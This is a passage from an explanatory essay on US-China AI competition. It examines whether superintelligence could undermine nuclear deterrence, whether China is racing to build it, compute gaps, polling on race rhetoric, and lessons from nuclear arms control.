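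To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's weapons, or block nearly all that the rival launched. Destroying them means finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and hitting them all at about the same time. If there were 100 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent. It would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each target to have a 99 per cent chance overall. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack beforehand, so even with an AGI's advice, a leader would struggle to know how likely it was to work.

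The defender could also make the problem harder by adding decoys or moving weapons at random. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Governments could keep hackers out by disconnecting their nuclear systems more thoroughly from other networks, and Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's are already not networked. A cyberattack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with something else. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

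Most of these countermeasures take time, and the most serious reply to Fearon is that a defender might not have enough. *superintelligence vs the second strike*, a post on LessWrong, argues that military progress has always been slow enough for states to protect their deterrents before anyone could defeat them. But a government that used superintelligence to automate military research might jump years or decades ahead of its rivals. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large enough lead could change the balance, and points out that a successful first strike could begin and end a war within hours.

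The two sides imagine leads of very different sizes. Fearon's argument is persuasive if the leader is a year or two ahead by today's standards, because a rival could add decoys faster than the leader could build and deploy a system to find every submarine. It is much weaker if the leader is decades ahead. Fearon concedes that delays and speed could matter for conventional missiles, and that restoring a weakened nuclear deterrent could itself be dangerous.

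Even a government that was decades ahead would have to decide to attack. The two analysts interviewed in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* doubt that it would. Its leaders would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons, trusting an untested system to work perfectly, and they could picture the consequences of failure much more easily than the benefits of success. The analysts also observe that America lost to the Taliban despite its unchallenged technological superiority. The leading government might not need to attack if it could prove its superiority and demand surrender, but a rival with nuclear weapons might not believe the proof.

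Rendall and colleagues quote a more radical objection, that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon grants that an AGI able to control the minds of a country's leaders could get past that country's deterrent. But he thinks that if we imagine anything the laws of physics permit, we should conclude that nobody can be trusted with AGI, including our own government. It would then make more sense to stop everyone from building it than to race for it. Rendall and colleagues think the real question about a system that powerful is whether humans would control it at all.

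A government may doubt its nuclear deterrent even when the deterrent still works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the mere impression that an adversary could locate a country's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do. In a crisis, leaders who thought they were about to lose their deterrent might use it while they still could. A rival would find it hard to convince them that they were wrong, because it would want to keep secret the evidence of how far ahead it was.

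## Is China running the same race?

Americans who argue about how to win the race to superintelligence usually assume that China is in it. They may mean that China competes in AI, that it is trying to build superintelligence, or that it wants to build it before America in order to dominate. A country can compete hard in AI without wanting superintelligence, or want superintelligence without planning to dominate anyone with it.

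Nobody seriously disputes that China is competing in AI. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030 and wrote of building a "first-mover advantage". President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" leading a new industrial transformation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. A year later DeepSeek released its V4 model, which Zhang (2026) describes as part of a push for self-sufficiency from chips to software. Within days, China's main planning agency blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

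Chinese companies also compete for customers abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that they offer models in local languages and build cloud infrastructure in emerging markets. By July 2026 China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

### Who tells the story of a Chinese race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, accepts that China competes but doubts that it is racing to superintelligence and to the lasting dominance that might follow. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

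His case rests on comparing how Americans and people in China describe Chinese AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument at length. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who promote it also stand to gain from it. On this view, the race to AGI is real, but it is mostly between American companies.

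*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, looked more closely at those companies. Lu set out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and interviews. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

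OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the White House's AI Action Plan. It cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, to buy more AI for government, and to relax copyright rules for training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

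The companies disagree about chip exports, though. Anthropic cites the contest with China as a reason to restrict them, and Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them. Some of the Biden officials behind the export controls had come from research groups that worried about catastrophic risks from AI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the wider literature and puts more weight on state actors and policy pundits, who see AI as vital to national security. So commercial self-interest explains part of the story's success, but probably not all of it.

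It also doesn't show whether the story is true. A company that sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate the number of burglars, but anyone who wants to know the real number still has to check the crime figures.

### What Chinese leaders plan for

China's nearest thing to a national AI strategy is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.

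China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a threshold that changes history. In the *People's Daily*, the planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Scharre describes AI similarly when he argues that it isn't a weapon.

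Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) writes that they want a general-purpose technology that will speed up many industries. One reason, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, is that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent and suspect that current methods won't reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project.

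Some prominent Chinese scientists are sceptical of current methods too. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that a true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. American labs have bet mostly on giving language models more computing power. Zhu wants AGI too, but disagrees with the American labs about how to build it.

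By these standards, it isn't obvious that the American government has been racing to superintelligence either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. In both countries, company founders have talked about AGI while many officials have talked about adoption and exports, and the biggest difference between the countries is how much money the founders have.

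### Evidence that China wants more than adoption

Several Chinese founders say plainly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has called it DeepSeek's destination. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, told its annual conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba's American rivals describe the same goal.

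Chinese companies that aim to build AGI have much less to spend on it than their American rivals. Zhipu AI, for example, has raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek's low costs show that spending is an imperfect guide to how serious a developer is. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the ban on advanced chips was.

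The Chinese state can also find large sums. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan, or nearly $140 billion, in financing for the AI industry over five years. This covers the whole supply chain, from chips to robots, not superintelligence specifically. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, credits China with "a government willing and able to mobilize resources behind strategic technologies". If Chinese leaders changed their minds about AGI, they could presumably move much of this money towards it.

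China is also developing military AI. Its government predicted in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in September 2025 the army paraded uncrewed aircraft and submarines through Beijing. The US-China commission found that the military programmes had achieved mixed success. They are good evidence of competition in autonomous weapons, but a drone can find a tank using AI far less capable than superintelligence.

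Chinese writers describe America as the dangerous party. Beijing Review (2026), a state-run magazine, complains that some Americans want nuclear-capable autonomous systems in the Asia-Pacific region, and warns that such a system could escalate a crisis before anyone could intervene.

### Xi's calls for human control

During a visit to the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged America and China to keep AI "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) cites China's account of the talks, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. Xi had made the same appeal in a July speech, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that also called for early-warning and emergency systems.

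This was a consistent theme well before the summit. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects earlier examples. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" could become a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. These remarks are real, though MIRI was looking for encouraging ones because it wants an international halt to superintelligence.

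It is less clear what Chinese policymakers mean by "controllable" AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* notes that they have used "controllability" for years in several senses, including political control and cybersecurity. A call for controllable AI could therefore come mainly from worry about chatbots criticising the Communist Party rather than from fear of a rogue superintelligence.

The word "superintelligence" may soon be just as hard to interpret. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If Chinese officials adopt the term, Americans who count how often they use it could wrongly conclude that China's plans have changed.

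### How much computing power does China have?

Chinese leaders need chips to build advanced AI, whatever their goals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has used satellite images to follow a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The group looks for finished buildings, moving fans on cooling towers, and parked cars, then combines these signs with company disclosures to estimate what is running inside.

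Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the data center's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, its power draw at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has grown more than fourfold since June 2025, but Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

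*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that America had about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. That gap, roughly five to one, is much narrower than the one between the two countries' largest sites.

The gap in production is far wider. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Huawei has very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

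China produces little of the world's AI computing power but owns 15 per cent of it because it has bought, and sometimes smuggled, foreign chips. Its future capacity therefore depends heavily on American policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200 chips, the Nvidia model that Trump agreed to let China buy, would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

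All these estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power without better customer records. H100 equivalents also compare only the peak speed of chips, and developers may find it harder to reach that speed on a less familiar chip. But the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If so, Chinese developers can already train large models without Nvidia.

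### How far behind are China's models?

Chinese models appear to be only months behind American ones, despite China having so few chips. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* (2026) put DeepSeek V4 three to six months behind the best American equivalent in April 2026. The article doesn't explain how the gap was measured, so the figure is only a rough guide. An essay for Australia's Lowy Institute similarly describes Chinese developers following close behind, "sometimes a bit closer to US models, sometimes a bit further".

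Comparisons like these leave out any models that American companies keep for their own researchers. They also depend on the task, since a Chinese model can match an American one on exam questions and still be worse at a week of unsupervised programming.

Chinese models can be close behind American ones even though China is far behind in chips. Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency, and they can learn from published methods and from American models' answers. These shortcuts help most when a developer is following someone else. To overtake America and then run millions of copies of an AI researcher, a country would need far more chips than it would to stay a few months behind. At present, China can follow closely but would struggle to lead for long.

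### The draft export controls

Chinese developers also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be strange if China thought it was building a decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that neither America nor China has imposed anything like the secrecy controls that surrounded nuclear weapons.

In October 2026 China moved a little in that direction when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The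 ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse.

The draft is compatible with several motives. A government might want the power to keep its best models at home because it is preparing for a race to superintelligence, because it wants to stop foreign companies from buying its start-ups, as Meta tried to do with Manus, or because it wants something to bargain with over chips. The draft's lenient treatment of open-source models fits the commercial explanations better, because publishing a model gives it to every rival at once.

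Beijing had already advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to America, for fear that they might reveal secrets. Together with the draft, this shows that Chinese officials think AI knowledge is worth guarding. The Pentagon guards jet engine designs for the same reason, so secrecy alone doesn't show that Chinese officials expect AI to take over the world.

### Why intentions are hard to infer

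Public statements are weak evidence because governments and companies can make them without acting on them. A country that is behind has a reason to favour rules that would slow the leader, whether or not it worries about losing control of AI. Chinese founders, like American ones, may talk about superintelligence to attract investors and staff.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing has secretly decided to race to superintelligence, and then hears Xi call for human control. If a racing government would make such a speech 80 per cent of the time and a non-racing one 90 per cent of the time, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 28 per cent.

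A government's use of scarce resources can reveal more than its speeches. China has made no concerted move to pool its scarce chips in one project, though it would probably need to do so to build AGI with its current supply. If a racing government would visibly pool its chips half the time, and any other government only 5 per cent of the time, then an analyst who sees no such project should lower the estimated probability that China is racing from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why Lu's observation about chips is better evidence than speeches.

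China's current spending on AI doesn't settle whether it is racing, because its leaders might want to race and be waiting until they have enough chips. Higher spending wouldn't settle it either, because the same data centre can be used to train a frontier model, run a factory's robots or answer schoolchildren's questions.

The missile gap showed how analysts can go wrong when they infer a rival's plans from what it could build. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government could take dangerous risks if it falsely believed it was in a close race, and cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before. It recommends monitoring how much electricity data centres use, how many chips smugglers bring in, and what China's most important researchers are doing. This monitoring would also help if China was racing while Washington thought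 it wasn't.

The evidence available in late 2026 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's main conclusion. China competes hard in AI and some of its companies aim at superintelligence, but there is little sign that its government is trying to get there first in order to dominate. This conclusion about the present doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI later, once its leaders saw what AI could do.

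### Could American racing make China race?

Rendall and colleagues think China isn't racing now but may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. Chinese leaders would have reason to worry, since they can read the White House's announcement that America seeks "global dominance" and have watched America restrict their supply of chips. If they came to believe that superintelligence was possible and that America would use it against them, they might decide they couldn't risk coming second.

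There are early signs of such a reaction. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls provoke Chinese countermeasures, which provoke stricter controls. Rhodium fears that a cornered China would look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai report that the conditions America attached to chip sales, including a stop in the United States for testing, increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors.

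Chinese commentators have also started to use the language of a race. According to Asia Times, some claimed before the September summit that Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. In March 2026, the South China Morning Post reported in a headline that China's chip industry was seeking more state support "for AI dominance". Chinese chipmakers can use American ambitions to ask for subsidies, as OpenAI did with China's.

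American rhetoric can also weaken the people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China advocating safety rules.

So far, China has mostly reacted by pursuing self-reliance. It is building its own chips and protecting its companies, which it would have good reason to do even without the prospect of superintelligence. If Beijing decided to race, it would probably act differently. It might concentrate its chips in one or two projects, stop companies from publishing their best models, and include AGI in its planning targets. The October draft would make it easier to stop publication, but it doesn't do so yet.

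If China begins to race, it may be hard to tell whether American rhetoric was the cause. Chinese leaders could conclude that superintelligence was close after seeing AI systems prove famous theorems and do much of the work of AI research, even if American officials never said so. But their response would still depend partly on what they thought the United States intended to do with superintelligence.

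## Does talk of races and wars change what people and governments do?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could help to start one, because Chinese leaders have to judge American intentions partly from what Americans say. The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of process the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank fails because depositors believe the rumour and hurry to withdraw their money.

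Race talk can only work like that rumour if three things happen. People who hear it must come to believe that their country is in a race, or that it ought to win one. Their government must then adopt policies it otherwise wouldn't have. Finally, the rival must respond by racing when it otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers can test the first step with experiments, but they can't test the other two that way because they can't rerun the decisions of the few governments involved.

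### What people think after hearing about a race

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes an experiment in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several messages about an AI arms race. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, in four random groups of about 500.

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which America and China were investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. The control group read nothing more. The second group read that America should invest much more to stay ahead, along with a leaked White House memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The third read that the race could cause catastrophic accidents, and that Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world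 war. The fourth read the same paragraph about accidents, but with a more hopeful quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of the world.

People then said whether they agreed with two statements: that America should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table combines the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*.

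| Extra message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The message about staying ahead of China didn't increase people's support for military AI. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the experiment might have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

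Only the Musk message had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but the change was smaller than that figure suggests. The average answer fell by about 0.17 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The result is also a little fragile, because the Hawking group read the same paragraph about accidents and didn't turn against military investment. With three messages and two statements, the study also made six comparisons, any of which could have shown an effect by chance.

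The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of the phrase "arms race", because all four groups had read it. But it showed that many people saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. Those who wanted more military AI were almost as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China (the correlation was −0.05). People who read the Musk message were more likely to treat racing and cooperating as alternatives.

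Psychologists have tested the effect of single words more directly. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a "beast" preying on the city and others that it was a "virus" infecting it, but both groups saw the same statistics. In the first experiment, readers of the "beast" version were roughly 18 percentage points more likely to propose tougher enforcement rather than social reform. Gerard Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in four follow-up experiments published in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that opinions about crime had shifted since their original study, and they found the effect again after revising the answer options.

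In 2017, Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Thibodeau compared the words "war" and "race" in an invented news article about cutting American carbon emissions. People who read the "war" version thought climate change more urgent than people who read the "race" version did, and were more willing to save energy. The race in the article had no rival country, so the result is weak evidence about a race with China, but it suggests that talk of war makes people want to act. What they want to do about AI presumably depends on whether they see China or the AI as the enemy.

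Effects like these are usually small. In 2002, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard reviewed earlier experiments and found that metaphors were only slightly more persuasive than literal language. The correlation was about 0.07, which means that the use of metaphor accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in people's attitudes.

A whole argument may change people's views more than a single word does. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. Those people became less supportive of regulating AI and more supportive of subsidies for adopting it.

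Most such experiments measure opinions within minutes, so they can't show how long a change lasts. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that the effects of political messages tend to fade, and that people who hear opposing arguments at different times mostly follow the latest one. But American politicians and companies have repeated the race story for years, and no short experiment can reproduce that repetition.

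Many Americans do believe one part of that story, that America could lose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of adults think China is more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent think America is, while a third aren't sure. Comparisons of the two countries' chips and models suggest that America is ahead. The mistaken impression is older than most of the race talk, which makes it hard to blame the talk for it. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 53 per cent of the people who rated China's AI research put it above average or best in the world, compared with 46 per cent of those who rated America's.

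### Whether the argument changes policy

Officials may respond to race talk even if the public doesn't. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects cases in which governments and companies cited the race as a reason not to regulate AI. Abiri calls their reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up safety rules because extra speed matters more to its security.

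At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and spy agencies. The next month Google told the White House that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a "global AI competition". In May Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Later that month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI arms race to China.

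Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The moratorium on state AI laws is a good test of this claim. Senators had heard the race argument many times, but in July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that it would stop states from protecting children and artists. President Trump returned to the race argument in December, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

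Even when the argument seems to succeed, it may not have caused the decision. A company that dislikes safety tests has a commercial reason to oppose them whatever China does, and its lobbyists will use whichever argument they expect to work. Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If so, some of them would probably have opposed regulation anyway and given another reason.

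Better evidence would come from officials who changed sides after hearing about China, especially if they gave that reason in their private records. Researchers could also look for two states that considered similar bills, where opponents mentioned China in only one.

Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. It would help only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers down, and the extra speed is worth more to national security than the protection the rules provide. On the first condition, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is harder to judge, because much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. A rule that adds little to a carmaker's costs over ten years could still delay an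 AI developer by a month at a critical time.

Counts of how often people use race language can mislead, because they also rise when people write more about AI. *Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles that described AI development as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI shrank.

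*Contending Frames* (2021), the Georgetown researchers' second study, compared the competition story with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush, and a world without work. A reader who came across all four would have had several ways to think about AI and several reasons to regulate it or leave it alone. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they can't show which story has dominated since.

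### Whether the rival responds to the words

Talk of an AI race could make American policy more aggressive without being self-fulfilling. It would be self-fulfilling only if it led China to start racing, through the sort of reaction political scientists call a security dilemma.

The missile gap comes closest to a historical example. Around 1960, Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Minuteman programme followed, then the Soviet Union began a huge build-up of its own, and by about 1970 it did have more land-based long-range missiles than America.

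The effect of the missile-gap talk is hard to isolate, though. Kennedy's government kept building missiles after learning that there was no gap, so the false belief can't have been its only reason. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build more missiles, including their humiliating retreat over Cuba in 1962. The Soviet build-up might have happened even if Americans had never talked about a missile gap.

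With AI, it is hard to separate the effects of what America says from the effects of what it does. Chinese chipmakers would be trying to replace Nvidia even if American officials had described their export controls as routine trade policy, because China would still be short of chips. To show that the words mattered, we would want evidence that Chinese leaders had cited American statements in private when they decided to race. It would also help if the decision came soon after a speech or a strategy document, when no new export control or AI breakthrough could explain it. The decision would have to be about racing to superintelligence, not just about self-reliance.

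So far the evidence is much weaker than that. A Chinese conference participant complained to Samm Sacks in 2025 that American talk of dominance made it harder to argue for safety, but this is one person's account, and that person doesn't speak for the Politburo. Competitive language also seems to be spreading beyond the United States and China. Abiri cites the European Commission's April 2025 plan to make Europe a global leader in AI, which stresses competitiveness. But European governments would presumably want growth even if nobody talked about a race.

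People who use race language can reply that they are describing a rivalry that already exists. Newspapers wrote about Chinese competition in January 2025 because DeepSeek had just released a very good model. Staying silent about a rival also doesn't make it harmless. British politicians who warned about German rearmament in the 1930s were describing something real, and Germany would have gone on rearming if they had kept quiet.

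This is a good reply if the claim is only that America and China compete in AI, but it is much less convincing if the claim is that China is racing to build superintelligence first, because there is little sign of that yet. A government that repeats the stronger claim risks making it true, just as the rumour in Merton's example ruined a bank that had been sound.

### Alarm as a reason to slow down

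Talk of an arms race can also make people want to prevent one. The researchers who signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons used the phrase for that purpose, and the only message that clearly changed opinion in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment was a warning about war. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, finds that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to support regulating it. This is only a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be more inclined to see risks. Average support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group that includes both of the countries supposedly in a race.

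Recent American polls suggest that years of race talk haven't persuaded the public to support racing. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Even among Republicans, whose president says America must win, 54 per cent said too fast. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

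In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent thought American companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent thought they should slow down.

Most Americans do care whether their country leads, however. Pew Research Center found that 43 per cent think it is extremely or very important for America to be the world leader in AI, and another 34 per cent think it is somewhat important. Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 per cent to 34), and people over 65 are more than twice as likely as those under 30 to do so. The party gap could mean that Republican voters are following their leaders, but they may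 have been more worried about China to begin with.

When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead, most tend to choose safety. In April 2026, most of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In another of the firm's surveys a year earlier, most voters wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China down, but most also preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result from a March poll, though its sponsor was a coalition of artists campaigning for limits on AI.

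These answers could understate the effect of race talk, because support for slowing down might be even higher if nobody had mentioned China. Officials in Washington also don't have to act on them. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of frontier AI companies are now calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but that Trump has resisted because he fears giving China an advantage.

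The outcome in Change Research's question was also milder than the one officials fear. The poll asked voters about China taking the lead in AI, which could mean little more than better chatbots and cheaper robots. Someone who would accept that in return for stricter rules might answer differently if they thought China was about to build a superintelligence and use it to dominate America.

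## Can AI competition be controlled as arms races have been?

Someone can believe that America and China are in an arms race over AI without wanting either to win. America and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades, but from the 1960s they also negotiated limits on the weapons they built. Each kept enough weapons to destroy the other, so the danger remained, but each could predict the other's plans more easily. People who hope for something similar with AI want governments to contain the competition through deterrence, inspection and agreement.

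### What nuclear arms control relied on

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. The freeze was possible because a missile silo takes a long time to build, stays where it is and shows up in satellite photographs. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to launchers. Inspectors could count them, but the same chip may help train a frontier model one week and run a bank's customer-service chatbot the next.

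SALT I limited missiles but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile, and America's stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Better algorithms would undermine a limit on chips in the same way, since they let a developer get a more capable model out of the same hardware.

The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection for forty years before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let Soviet and American inspectors watch the other country destroy its missiles. Those inspectors could measure a missile's container without learning how to build the missile. AI inspectors would have to be more careful, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model.

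The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and inspectors would have the same difficulty telling what a data centre is used for.

Nuclear powers could tolerate a little cheating on arms control agreements because they could still retaliate if attacked. A country that kept a promise not to build superintelligence would have only its nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If Fearon is right that those weapons would still deter an attack, inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation.

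Crisis communications would be the easiest part of arms control to copy, because they did not require anyone to count or inspect weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war.

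### Deterrence by sabotage

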